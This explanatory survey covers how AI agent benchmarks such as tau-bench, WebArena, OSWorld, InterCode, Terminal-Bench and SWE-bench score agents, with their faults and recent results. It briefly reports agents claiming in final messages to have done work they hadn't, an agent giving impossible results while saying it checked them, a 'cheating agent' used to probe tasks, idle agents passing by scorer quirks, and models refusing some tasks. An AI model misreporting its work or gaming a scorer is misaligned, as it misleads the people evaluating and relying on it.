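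tau-bench, from the company Sierra, checks the whole database instead. It tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it, follows the company's written policy and uses tools to look up or change bookings and orders. At the end, the scorer compares the database with the state it should be in. For some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain a particular piece of text. Since the comparison covers everything, an agent that rebooks the right flight but also cancels somebody else's will fail.

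In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The correct final database is therefore the same as the initial one, and the task has no required text.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent that talked to the customers passed about 35% of the airline tasks. They also tested an agent that replies with everything in the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because it also passed a few tasks where the required text was short, such as "4".

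The database comparison works as designed here, since the database was supposed to stay unchanged and did. But an unchanged database doesn't prove that the agent refused for the right reason, because an agent that crashed would leave it in the same state. The scorer would need further evidence, such as a record that the agent looked up the ticket, or a reason for the refusal.

The target state can also be wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults. Some answer keys have the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy will fail. Other tasks refer to dates in the past, which makes the requested change impossible. Princeton now offers a clean set with the other 26 tasks. Its stated reasons for removal don't include the do-nothing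 problem, so an idle agent may still pass some of them.

Sierra has since added many fixes from users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the corrected release, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026, and the original version is now marked as outdated. A tau-bench score is now hard to interpret unless the version is given.

OSWorld uses state checks for desktop work, such as editing a document or changing a browser setting. Some of its tasks have more than one correct final state. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs at once also double-spaces the empty line, but selecting them one at a time doesn't. Both results are acceptable, so the scorer must be written to accept either.

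### How often WebArena's checks are wrong

Zhu and colleagues looked mainly for errors that make WebArena's scores too high. Reviewers who checked the episodes by hand found a larger error that makes the scores too low.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed the failures of agents based on GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. They changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met every requirement. This raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the set-up, and the best agent went from 30.9% to 38.2%. Common reasons for wrongly recorded failures were that a correct answer was in the wrong format or that the check had missed changes to the site. They did not review the successes, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

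The errors were large enough to change a conclusion. One agent passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 43 with a limit of 25, so allowing more steps seemed to make it worse. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, which are practically the same.

AgentRewardBench, an earlier set of human verdicts, shows a bigger gap. It contains 1,302 episodes from five web benchmarks, which people labelled as successes or failures. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares these labels with the benchmarks' own scores. The WebArena results were as follows.

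| Model | Success according to people | Success according to WebArena's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The checks scored the best model 24 points lower than people did, but the worst model only four points lower. This shrank the gap between the two models from 33 points to 12. Better agents lose more because a strict check can only lower an agent's score on tasks it would otherwise have passed. WebShop's scorer also underrated its expert shoppers.

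People also judged that about one in five of the episodes WebArena's checks passed were failures. But the evidence as a whole suggests that the original scores were too low for capable agents, despite the faults that Zhu and colleagues found.

The repaired version, *WebArena Verified*, keeps the same websites but revises the tasks and checks. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks, corrected wrong answer keys and rewrote ambiguous instructions. They report about 11% fewer false rejects, but they measured this on only one agent.

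In ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the agent fills in a short form instead of replying in free text. It states whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page, and whether it succeeded. If it failed, it gives a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", so an empty reply no longer passes an impossible task. In one example from the documentation, the task is to report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent writes "Jan" for one month and "March" for another, and the scorer converts all the month names to the same form before comparing the counts. This scoring method replaces both the LLM judge and the search for phrases in the reply.

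For actions on the site, the new scorer examines a log of the requests the browser sent. Researchers can save the log and score the episode again years later, even without the websites. But this partly abandons outcome scoring, because the log shows how the agent did the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that works through a site's programming interface instead of clicking on its pages. Baya can create the requested forum post, but the browser never sends the request the scorer checks for, so the scorer marks the task as failed. For some tasks, the researchers went back to WebArena's original checks of the page.

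WebArena Verified Hard, a smaller set of difficult tasks, has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in ServiceNow's documentation. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

### Letting a model judge the episode

Researchers can't inspect a live website's database, and any answer key may be out of date within a week. Online-Mind2Web, which Xue and colleagues introduced, has 300 tasks on 136 real websites and scores them with an LLM judge called WebJudge.

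WebJudge first lists the task's key points, such as the location and minimum rating for a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot from the episode, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the relevant ones. Finally, it uses the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded.

WebJudge selects screenshots because a judge is less reliable when it is given every screenshot from a long episode. OpenAI's Operator, the best agent in the study, often produced more than 100. But a judge that sees only the last screenshot may miss that the agent set the wrong filter 40 steps earlier. WebJudge also ignores the agent's final message, because agents often claimed to have done things that they hadn't.

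To test the judges, people labelled every episode from six agents. At least two people looked at each one, and a third settled disagreements.

| Judge | What it uses | Agreement with people (GPT-4o) | Agreement with people (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | Actions and the agent's reasoning | 66.9% | – |
| WebVoyager | All screenshots and the final message | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Autonomous Evaluation | Last screenshot, actions and the final message | 79.4% | 79.5% |
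| WebJudge | Selected screenshots and actions | 83.6% | 85.7% |

These agreement rates overstate how good the judges are, because four of the six agents failed about 70% of the time. A judge that always answered "failure" would agree with people on about 70% of those agents' episodes. The AgentTrek judge, which was tested only on three of those four agents, agreed with people slightly less often than that.

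WebJudge is clearly better than guessing, but its errors vary by agent. The published rates for the o4-mini version imply that, out of 300 episodes, it passed about 20 of Operator's failures and rejected about 29 of its successes. With Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7, it passed about 13 failures and rejected about 40 successes. Human graders put Operator five points ahead of Claude, at 61.3% to 56.3%, while WebJudge put it 11 points ahead. The average error in the success rate was only 3.8 points, but anyone using WebJudge to compare these two agents would have overestimated Operator's lead.

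Judging is also expensive, because WebJudge calls a model for every screenshot. Xue and colleagues trained a small model to select the screenshots, which reduced the calls to a large model to two per episode and raised the agreement to 87%.

Newer judges have had similar results. *StructAgent* (2026) used the WebJudge method with a more recent model, Qwen3.5-27B, and compared its verdicts with human ones on 150 episodes. The verdicts matched on 129, or 86%. The judge passed seven failures and rejected 14 successes.

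Much higher figures usually come from an easier comparison. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge and a set of program checks agreed 99.87% of the time, but nearly all of the tasks have a fixed answer that a program can match, such as a number or a list. Comparing an answer with a key is much easier than working out from screenshots whether a task is finished. The figure also measures agreement between two automatic scorers, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake that both make.

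### Frozen copies and live sites

The choice of scorer depends largely on whether the websites are copies or live sites. Copies are stable and free of CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Live sites keep changing, but they are more varied than the limited number of copies available.

Copies of websites can be very large, and they can become harder to use over time. WebArena's GitLab site alone takes up more than 100 gigabytes. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified because its developers could no longer download the copy of Wikipedia that the tasks need. An agent's success on a copy of a shop from 2023 also doesn't show whether it can use a modern one. *TimeWarp* tries to reduce this last problem by rebuilding the same sites with designs from different periods.

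Tasks on live websites can expire. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, which appeared in 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They promise to replace expired tasks in Online-Mind2Web with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years may then cover different tasks.

Many sites also block agents. Xue and colleagues excluded tasks on sites with strong bot protection, so even a live benchmark leaves out part of the real web. This seems hard to avoid, because a task on a site that blocks every agent can't be used to compare them. The blocking still matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use an agent.

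OSWorld runs on virtual machines, but some of its browser tasks use real websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because sites had changed their layout, addresses or features. They estimate that these broken tasks lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open agent, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks. This looks like an upper limit, since 13 out of 46 is also 28%, and the score would drop that much only if the agent could otherwise have passed every broken task.

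XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024, and still received about 300 reports of problems. About ten people spent two months fixing them for OSWorld-Verified, which came out in July 2025. They mostly changed the checks, to keep the tasks the same. Where a ticket site blocked agents, they switched to a similar one, and they extended booking periods so that the dates would not run out so quickly. XLANG Lab concluded that reliable scoring takes more human work than it had expected, and it plans to replace some live pages with simulated ones.

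Live tasks can also be too easy. Several companies had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, which has tasks on 15 live sites. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searches Google, clicks on a result and looks for the answer on that page. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web. The WebVoyager judge made tasks even easier to pass by accepting the agents' final messages as true. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) later found that some WebVoyager tasks are ambiguous and that researchers run the tasks inconsistently.

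A frozen copy of a website with repaired checks is better for comparing two models, because neither agent's score can suffer from a change to the site. A live test is more useful to someone who needs to know whether an agent works on the current web, but only if they run it themselves and look at some of the episodes.

### Recent scores

The following are among the highest recent scores. The sources are given below the table.

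| Benchmark | Score | System | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 90.2% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | about 72% |
| tau-bench, airline | 79.3% | Claude Fable 5.1 | – |
| WebArena | 71.6% | OpAgent | 78% |
| OSWorld 2.0, full success | 41.7% | Claude Fable 5.1 | – |
| τ-Knowledge | 37.4% | – | – |
| WebArena-Pro | 37.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – |

OSWorld-Verified has little room left to measure progress. In July 2025 the best system succeeded on 60.8% of tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86% without any extra software, well above the estimated human success rate. The few remaining failures may be due as much to faults still present in the checks as to the models.

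WebArena has slightly more room for improvement, since the 71.6% on Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard is below the human score. But the difference is less than seven points, and reviewers have found errors at least that large in the original checks, so a lead of a few points on the unrepaired version isn't good evidence that one agent is better.

tau-bench no longer separates the leading models either. Steel.dev lists several between 77% and 80%, from different versions of the test. It also lists results for the same model from different cloud providers. On the corrected airline tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 79.3% through Anthropic's own service, 76.7% through Google and 74.7% through Microsoft's Azure. The choice of provider made more difference than the choice between several of the top models.

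In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested Online-Mind2Web on 22 combinations of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools. The best combination, GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct, scored only 42.3% and cost $171 for the whole test. The scaffold affected the price much more than the score. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% for $246 with SeeAct, and 40% for $1,577 with another scaffold, Browser-Use.

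The harder successors are now more informative. *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and some of them require the agent to understand audio or video. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 37%, and no open-source model scored above 27.7%. τ-Knowledge, in which a customer-service agent must find information in a large body of company documents, also leaves a lot of room for improvement. Barres (2026), one of its developers, reports that the best score rose from 25.5% in March to 37.4% in May.

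OSWorld 2.0 separates the newest models most clearly, although the results come from different set-ups. It gives partial credit, so these scores are not success rates. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. Steel.dev lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.5 could send several actions at once and Opus could not.

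Partial credit understates the differences between the agents, as it does in WebShop. Simular Sai, an agent from a company that helped create OSWorld 2.0, scored 73% with partial credit, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. It completed 28% of the tasks in full, compared with 42% for Claude.

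## Scoring work done at a command line

Scoring involves less guesswork at a command line than on a website. The agent's commands and the computer's output are both text, and afterwards a program can list every file that changed. Researchers could also reuse tasks from older benchmarks, which contained large numbers of coding questions with reference answers.

Those older benchmarks gave the model one try at writing code and never showed it the code running. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) objected in *InterCode* that programmers run their code, read the error message and fix the problem, while a model with one try can fail because of a typo. InterCode turns the old questions into episodes in which the agent runs commands and sees the results.

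### A container, a dataset and a reward function

An InterCode environment consists of a container, a dataset and a reward function. The container is a sealed-off computer system that the software Docker builds from a written recipe, so every researcher gets the same one and the agent can't damage anything outside it. The dataset needs only two fields, a query (the instruction) and a "gold" command that produces the correct answer. The reward function compares the agent's result with the correct one.

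Yang and colleagues built three environments, each in under 200 lines of code. Bash is the usual language for giving commands to a Linux computer, and SQL for querying databases.

| Environment | Source of the questions | Tasks | What the scorer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | NL2Bash | 200 | Last output and changed files |
| SQL | Spider | 1,034 | Rows in the last output |
| Python | MBPP | 117 | The submitted function |

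The SQL and Python questions needed almost no changes. The Bash questions needed more work because they did not refer to actual files that an agent could act on. The designers started with 1,000 of the more complex commands, removed those the container couldn't run, added specific file names to vague requests and built file systems to match. This left 200 tasks.

To check the Bash and SQL scorers, the designers submitted each gold command as an agent's answer and confirmed that it earned a reward of 1. This catches broken tasks, but it doesn't test whether the scorer accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones that look different.

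### Comparing files and output

A Bash task asks the agent for information, such as the number of files in a folder, or for a change, such as adding a line to a file. The scorer handles both with one formula:

r = 0.34 × output similarity + 0.33 × (1 − erf(d)) + 0.33 × (shared changes with correct contents / shared changes)

The first part compares the words in the agent's last output with those in the gold command's output. In the second, d is the number of file changes made by the agent or the gold command but not both. The function erf is 0 when d is 0, about 0.84 when d is 1 and almost 1 after that, so a single missing or unnecessary change loses the agent most of the marks for this part. The third part covers the files that both changed. It compares their MD5 hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, to see whether the contents match. If the agent and the gold command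 have no changes in common, the agent gets full marks for this part. Yang and colleagues say they chose the weights arbitrarily.

The formula gives some odd partial scores. If the task is to add a line to a file, an agent that adds the wrong line gets 0.33 for its file changes, while an agent that does nothing gets 0.38, because the third part defaults to full marks. On a question that requires no changes, any agent that leaves the files alone gets 0.66 before its answer is scored. These scores don't affect the success rate, which doesn't count partial credit.

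Full marks are hard to get, and the scorer can reject an answer that most people would accept. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction is to "Count md5sum of all '*.py' files" in a folder. The gold command prints a combined MD5 hash of the files, followed by a dash. GPT-3.5 first answered 4, the number of files, which is a reasonable reading of "count". On its fourth try, it ran the same chain of commands as the gold solution but removed the dash. The scorer apparently required the dash, because the episode continued for six more turns and failed.

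### Comparing database rows

The SQL scorer compares the rows from the agent's last query with the rows from the gold query:

r = (rows in both lists / rows in either list) × (τ + 1) / 2

Kendall's τ measures whether the shared rows are in the same order. It is the number of pairs of shared rows in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The result runs from −1 to 1. The designers rescaled it to a range of 0 to 1 with the formula (τ + 1) / 2, which is given in appendix A.3 but not in the paper's main text.

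Suppose the correct answer is four names in order of age: Ana, Ben, Cora, Dev. The agent returns five: Ana, Cora, Ben, Eli, Fay.

- Three names are in both lists and six are in at least one, so the overlap is 3/6.
- The shared names form three pairs. Ben and Cora are the wrong way round and the other two pairs are right, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3.
- The order factor is (1/3 + 1) / 2 = 2/3.
- The reward is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

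This formula depends heavily on row order. An agent that returns all the correct rows in reverse gets τ = −1 and a reward of 0, the same as for an error message. Column order matters too, so ("Ross", 29) gets no credit if the answer key has (29, "Ross"). Scoring row order is reasonable when the user asked for a sorted list, but many questions don't mention an order. One asks for each continent's id, name and number of countries, and an agent that lists the continents alphabetically could fail it.

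The scorer can also accept wrong answers because it checks only the returned rows, not the query. A query with faulty logic gets full marks if it happens to return the right rows from this particular database.

Python tasks avoid most of these problems. The reward is the share of unit tests that the agent's function passes, so the function doesn't have to resemble the gold solution. The agent can also write and run its own tests before submitting. Benchmarks built from real code repositories score repairs similarly.

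### How much did interaction help?

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared agents' success rates in a single try with those in a setting called "Try Again", in which the agent has up to ten turns and sees the output of each command.

| Model | SQL, one turn | SQL, Try Again | Bash, one turn | Bash, Try Again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 73.7% | 34.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 46.5% |
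| text-davinci-003 | 7.4% | 15.6% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.6% | 6.3% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-4's jump on SQL is less impressive than it looks, because an agent with one turn has to guess the table names and usually guesses wrong. With more turns, it can look them up, and 60% of GPT-3.5's second commands did something like this. When the question included the table and column names, GPT-3.5 succeeded 67.9% of the time with one turn and 72.8% with ten, so its gain from extra turns fell from about 37 percentage points to five. This comparison did not include GPT-4.

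Looking up table names is a skill that database analysts use all the time, but a one-turn test that withholds the names mostly measures luck, so it is a poor baseline.

### The reward as a stopping signal

A more serious problem with Try Again is that the episode ends as soon as the reward reaches 1, so the agent never has to decide whether its answer is right. It can make ten guesses, and if each had an independent 10% chance of being correct, it would succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

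The agent also sees its reward after every turn, and its instructions explain that this number shows how close it is to the correct answer. In the example with the names, the agent could learn from a reward of 1/3 that it had some of the right rows, then add or remove rows and see how the reward changed. A real user might notice that something looks wrong but could not give an exact score, because calculating it requires the correct answer, which a user who needs the agent doesn't have.

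Try Again also departs from InterCode's definition of an episode, in which the agent gets a reward only after it submits an answer. Yang and colleagues wanted to see how well agents correct errors when they get feedback, so the success rates shouldn't be read as the chance that an agent will answer correctly in ordinary use.

GPT-3.5 was also tested with two methods, ReAct and Plan & Solve, that let the agent decide when to stop and don't show it the reward. In ReAct, the agent alternates between written reasoning and commands, and in Plan & Solve it writes a plan first.

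| Setting | SQL | Bash |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 10.5% | 34.5% |
| Try Again | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| ReAct | 58.7% | 20.5% |
| Plan & Solve | 49.1% | 28.0% |

On SQL, both methods beat Try Again, so interaction helped even without the reward. On Bash, both did worse than a single try. The missing reward may not be the only reason for the Bash result, because their prompts also differ from Try Again's in other ways, including worked examples. Still, the only evidence that interaction helped GPT-3.5 on Bash comes from the setting where the agent could see when it was right.

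The same problem affects the comparison with people. The designers attempted 15 of the SQL tasks and solved 13, or 87%, but unlike GPT-4, they had to decide when to submit. The comparison therefore favors GPT-4, which scored 73.7%, though 15 tasks are too few to measure the gap.

InterCode's capture-the-flag tasks make it easier for the agent to know when to stop. In these security puzzles, the agent searches the files for a hidden string, or "flag". Flags have a recognisable format, so the agent can usually tell from the environment that it has finished. The scorer only has to compare the submitted string with the correct flag.

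### Hand-written tasks with their own tests

Terminal-Bench is now the best-known benchmark for work at a command line. A team led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute released it in May 2025, according to *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the project's partners. Each task has an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026).

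This is close to InterCode's design, but the reference solution only shows that the task is possible. The tests check whether the final state of the container matches what the instruction asked for, so the agent can take any route to the goal, as in WebShop. The drawback is that someone has to write tests for every task. InterCode got 1,034 SQL tasks with almost no work, while the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 took more than 100 contributors and reviewers.

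The tasks are also much longer and more varied than finding a row in a database. One task in the Terminal-Bench launch announcement is to build the Linux kernel from source code. Another is to fit two peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of how a material scatters light. The file gives wavelengths instead of the usual wavenumbers, and the agent failed to convert them. Its results included impossible values such as negative peak heights, yet it said it was checking whether they made sense. Romero Calvo, He and colleagues note in *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* that the scoring ignores the agent's own account of its work, so such a claim does not raise the score.

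*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that hand-written tasks often differ from what developers really do, so a high score may not mean that an agent is good at routine work. This seems a fair criticism of a benchmark designed to be difficult, since an agent that can build a kernel may still be careless with everyday tasks.

### Five versions in 16 months

Terminal-Bench has changed often, partly because models improved and partly because users kept finding faults.

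| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, more time allowed |

One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench was to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution could work one day and fail the next (Merrill and Shaw, 2025, *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*). For version 2.0, the team checked every task by hand and with language models.

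Six months after Terminal-Bench was released, 28 of its 89 tasks had to be repaired. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes three kinds of fault. Nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had since changed. Eight did not allow enough time or computing power for at least one valid solution. Others had tests that didn't match the instructions. In one, the instructions asked for a query for the database system PostgreSQL, but the tests required the language of a different system, Spark, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

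The repairs raised most scores, by as much as 12 points. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on both versions and found that their ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Even with a correlation this high, agents with similar scores can still swap places, and leaderboard readers usually care about the order of those close rivals.

Time limits can also distort the scores. Buchanan and colleagues kept the same OpenAI model but replaced OpenAI's Codex scaffold with Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's own simple scaffold. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, and allowing more time per task closed the gap. Terminus 2 was slower and had been running out of time on tasks the model could do.

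Terminal-Bench 3.0 has a stricter task review than earlier versions. According to the project, automatic checks, model judges and several human reviewers examine each proposed task. The team also runs the reference solution, leading agents and a "cheating agent" on it. The tests run in a separate container from the agent, which makes some kinds of cheating harder.

For version 4.0, the team gave agents eight hours per task, so that the leading models rarely run out of time. It removed two tasks that all the newest models solved in five out of five attempts, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions, and two with other unresolved problems.

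Terminal-Bench also introduced a rule for version numbers. If the first number changes, researchers must run their agents again, because the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed. If only the second number changes, they can re-score their saved results, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid. The benchmark has since moved to version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes as the same 66 tasks with updated scorers.

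### Scores in 2026

In May 2025, Merrill and Shaw reported that Claude Opus 4 led the first version of Terminal-Bench with a score of 43.2%. By October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3%, and Vals AI had archived the test.

The table compares the same models on versions 2.1, 3.0 and 4.0. Claude models used the Claude Code scaffold and GPT models used Codex. The figures for 2.1 and 3.0 come from Terminal-Bench, and those for 4.0 come from Snorkel AI.

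| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The models' scores differed more on the harder tasks. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were about five points apart on version 2.1 and almost 13 points apart on version 3.0.

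The change from 3.0 to 4.0 is more troubling. Fable 5 gained nearly 11 points, while no other model moved by more than about three. It went from level with GPT-5.6 Sol to seven points ahead, although most of the tasks were the same. The longer time limit and the removal of tasks that models refused may have helped Fable 5 more than the others, or the two sets of runs may have used different settings. Either way, someone reading the July results would have reached a different view of which model was better.

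Newer models have made rapid progress on version 4.0. In October 2026, Snorkel AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 64.8%, plus or minus about three points. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tied at 58.2%. The full test cost about $3,300 with Astra and about $600 with Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 had the most expensive run on the list, which cost $9,600 and scored 12.4%.

In late November, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Each of the 66 tasks is worth about 1.5 points, so first and third place differ by about two tasks.

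## Turning repository history into repair tasks

Terminal-Bench's contributors wrote their tasks and tests by hand. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead built 2,294 tasks from repairs that programmers had already made to real software. In each task, a model is given the code as it stood before the repair and asked to fix it. The model succeeds if its fix passes the programmers' own tests.

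### How programmers record a repair

Programmers keep a project's code in a *repository*, a folder that also stores earlier versions. Each saved set of changes is a *commit*, and anyone with the repository can restore the code as it was at any commit. Many projects keep their repositories on GitHub, a website where others can read the code and suggest changes.

An *issue* is a fault report or feature request posted on the project's GitHub page. To fix a fault, a programmer changes a copy of the code and opens a *pull request*, a request for the project's maintainers to accept the change. If they agree, they *merge* the pull request, making the change part of the project.

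A *unit test* for a function that adds up a shopping basket might pass in items costing $2 and $3 and check that the function returns $5. Programmers often add a test along with a repair, both to show that the repair works and to catch the bug if somebody later reintroduces it.

A merged pull request can supply every part of a benchmark task. The issue it resolves becomes the instruction, and the code before the repair becomes the environment. The programmers' code change is the gold patch, and their tests score the agent's attempt.

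### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 repositories of popular Python software because popular projects tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors. They include the web framework Django, the algebra system SymPy and the charting library matplotlib. Together the 12 had 93,139 pull requests.

The first filter is a program that keeps only merged pull requests that both resolve an issue and change a test file. It detects a resolved issue from phrases such as "fixes #24" in the title, description or commit messages, and a test file from a word like "test" in its path. This left 11,407 candidates.

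The program then separates each pull request's changes to test files, which become the hidden tests, from all other changes, which become the gold patch. The instruction consists of the issue's title and text, plus any comments posted before the pull request's first commit. It excludes later comments because they might reveal the solution.

The second filter runs the tests twice. It first resets the code to its state before the pull request, installs it, adds the new tests and records which ones pass. It then applies the gold patch and runs the same tests again. The filter keeps a candidate only if at least one test changes from fail to pass, since otherwise the tests could not distinguish repaired code from broken code.

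| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from 12 repositories | 93,139 | – |
| Merged, resolves an issue and changes tests | 11,407 | 12% |
| Runs properly and has a fail-to-pass test | 2,294 | 20% |

The second filter also removes candidates whose first test run fails because the tests use code that does not exist yet. Usually the gold patch introduces a new function and the tests call it by name. The issue rarely mentions the name, so even a good programmer would have to guess it. The filter missed at least one such case, described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The tests for a task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention.

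The main job Jimenez and colleagues did by hand was working out how to install each project. Old code often needs old versions of Python and other packages. The team read the projects' documentation and wrote one set-up for each release, which many tasks could share.

The tasks are less varied than the number of repositories suggests. Django supplies 850 and SymPy 386, together more than half of the benchmark, while Flask supplies 11. The filters also exclude repairs that came without tests. When Jimenez and colleagues dropped the test requirement to collect training data from 37 other repositories, they found about 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests.

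### One task from issue to verdict

Sphinx is a program that turns notes in source code into formatted documentation. Its Napoleon extension has a setting, `napoleon_use_param`, that changes how it presents a function's parameters, or inputs. In the task sphinx-8713, a user reports that Napoleon formats the "Other Parameters" section incorrectly when this setting is on. The report includes examples that reproduce the fault and the piece of source code that the user suspects is causing it.

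The model receives this text and the code from before the repair, but not the gold patch or the new tests. Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained on other repairs. In this experiment, the input also included the full contents of the files that the gold patch changes, so the model did not have to search for them.

SWE-Llama edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The developers' version checks the setting first, as Napoleon already did for ordinary parameters.

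To score the patch, a program resets the code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. One test checks the documentation that Napoleon produces when the setting is off. SWE-Llama's patch got this output wrong, so it failed the task.

A correct repair must change the behavior when the setting is on and leave all other behavior unchanged. The possible results, simplified, are as follows.

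| Patch | Setting on | Setting off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Wrong | Right | Fail |
| SWE-Llama's patch | Presumably right | Wrong | Fail |
| Developers' patch | Right | Right | Pass |

Fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch fixes the reported fault, and pass-to-pass tests check whether it breaks something that used to work. SWE-bench counts a task as resolved only if every test of both kinds passes and, unlike WebShop, gives no partial credit. A test that produces no result counts as a failure, and so does a patch that can't be applied to the code.

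A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The typical gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function, but the model has to find that function among roughly 400,000 lines of code.

Even a large number of pass-to-pass tests can miss breakage, because the scorer runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, not all of the project's tests. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks a distant part of the program can still pass.

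SWE-Llama had to write its patch in one try, without running anything. Agents now work on these tasks much as they do on InterCode. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up in which the agent has a command line and a text editor. It can search the code, reproduce the fault and run the project's existing tests before it submits, but it cannot see the hidden tests.

### Free tests and what they assume

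Scoring a repair this way takes little extra work because the tests already exist. Sphinx's developers wrote theirs years earlier to check that Sphinx worked, whereas WebArena needed a separate check for each task that changed a website. The repair scorer needs no LLM judge or human marker, and it accepts any patch that passes the tests, however different it looks from the gold patch.

This approach needs storage and computing power. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the containers for 731 tasks of a later version took up 2.3 terabytes.

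The method assumes that tests written for one repair can fairly test every other repair. The developers who wrote them usually had their own solution in mind and had no reason to consider others. If their repair printed a particular error message, the test might require those exact words, and a patch with a clearer message would fail. The tests can also be too weak, since a developer who already knows that the repair works may check only one example.

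A second assumption is that the issue contains enough information to write a fix that passes the tests. People write issues to start a conversation, and the project's developers often settle the details later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* makes both points about tasks from open-source projects, whose descriptions, code and tests "do not always line up".

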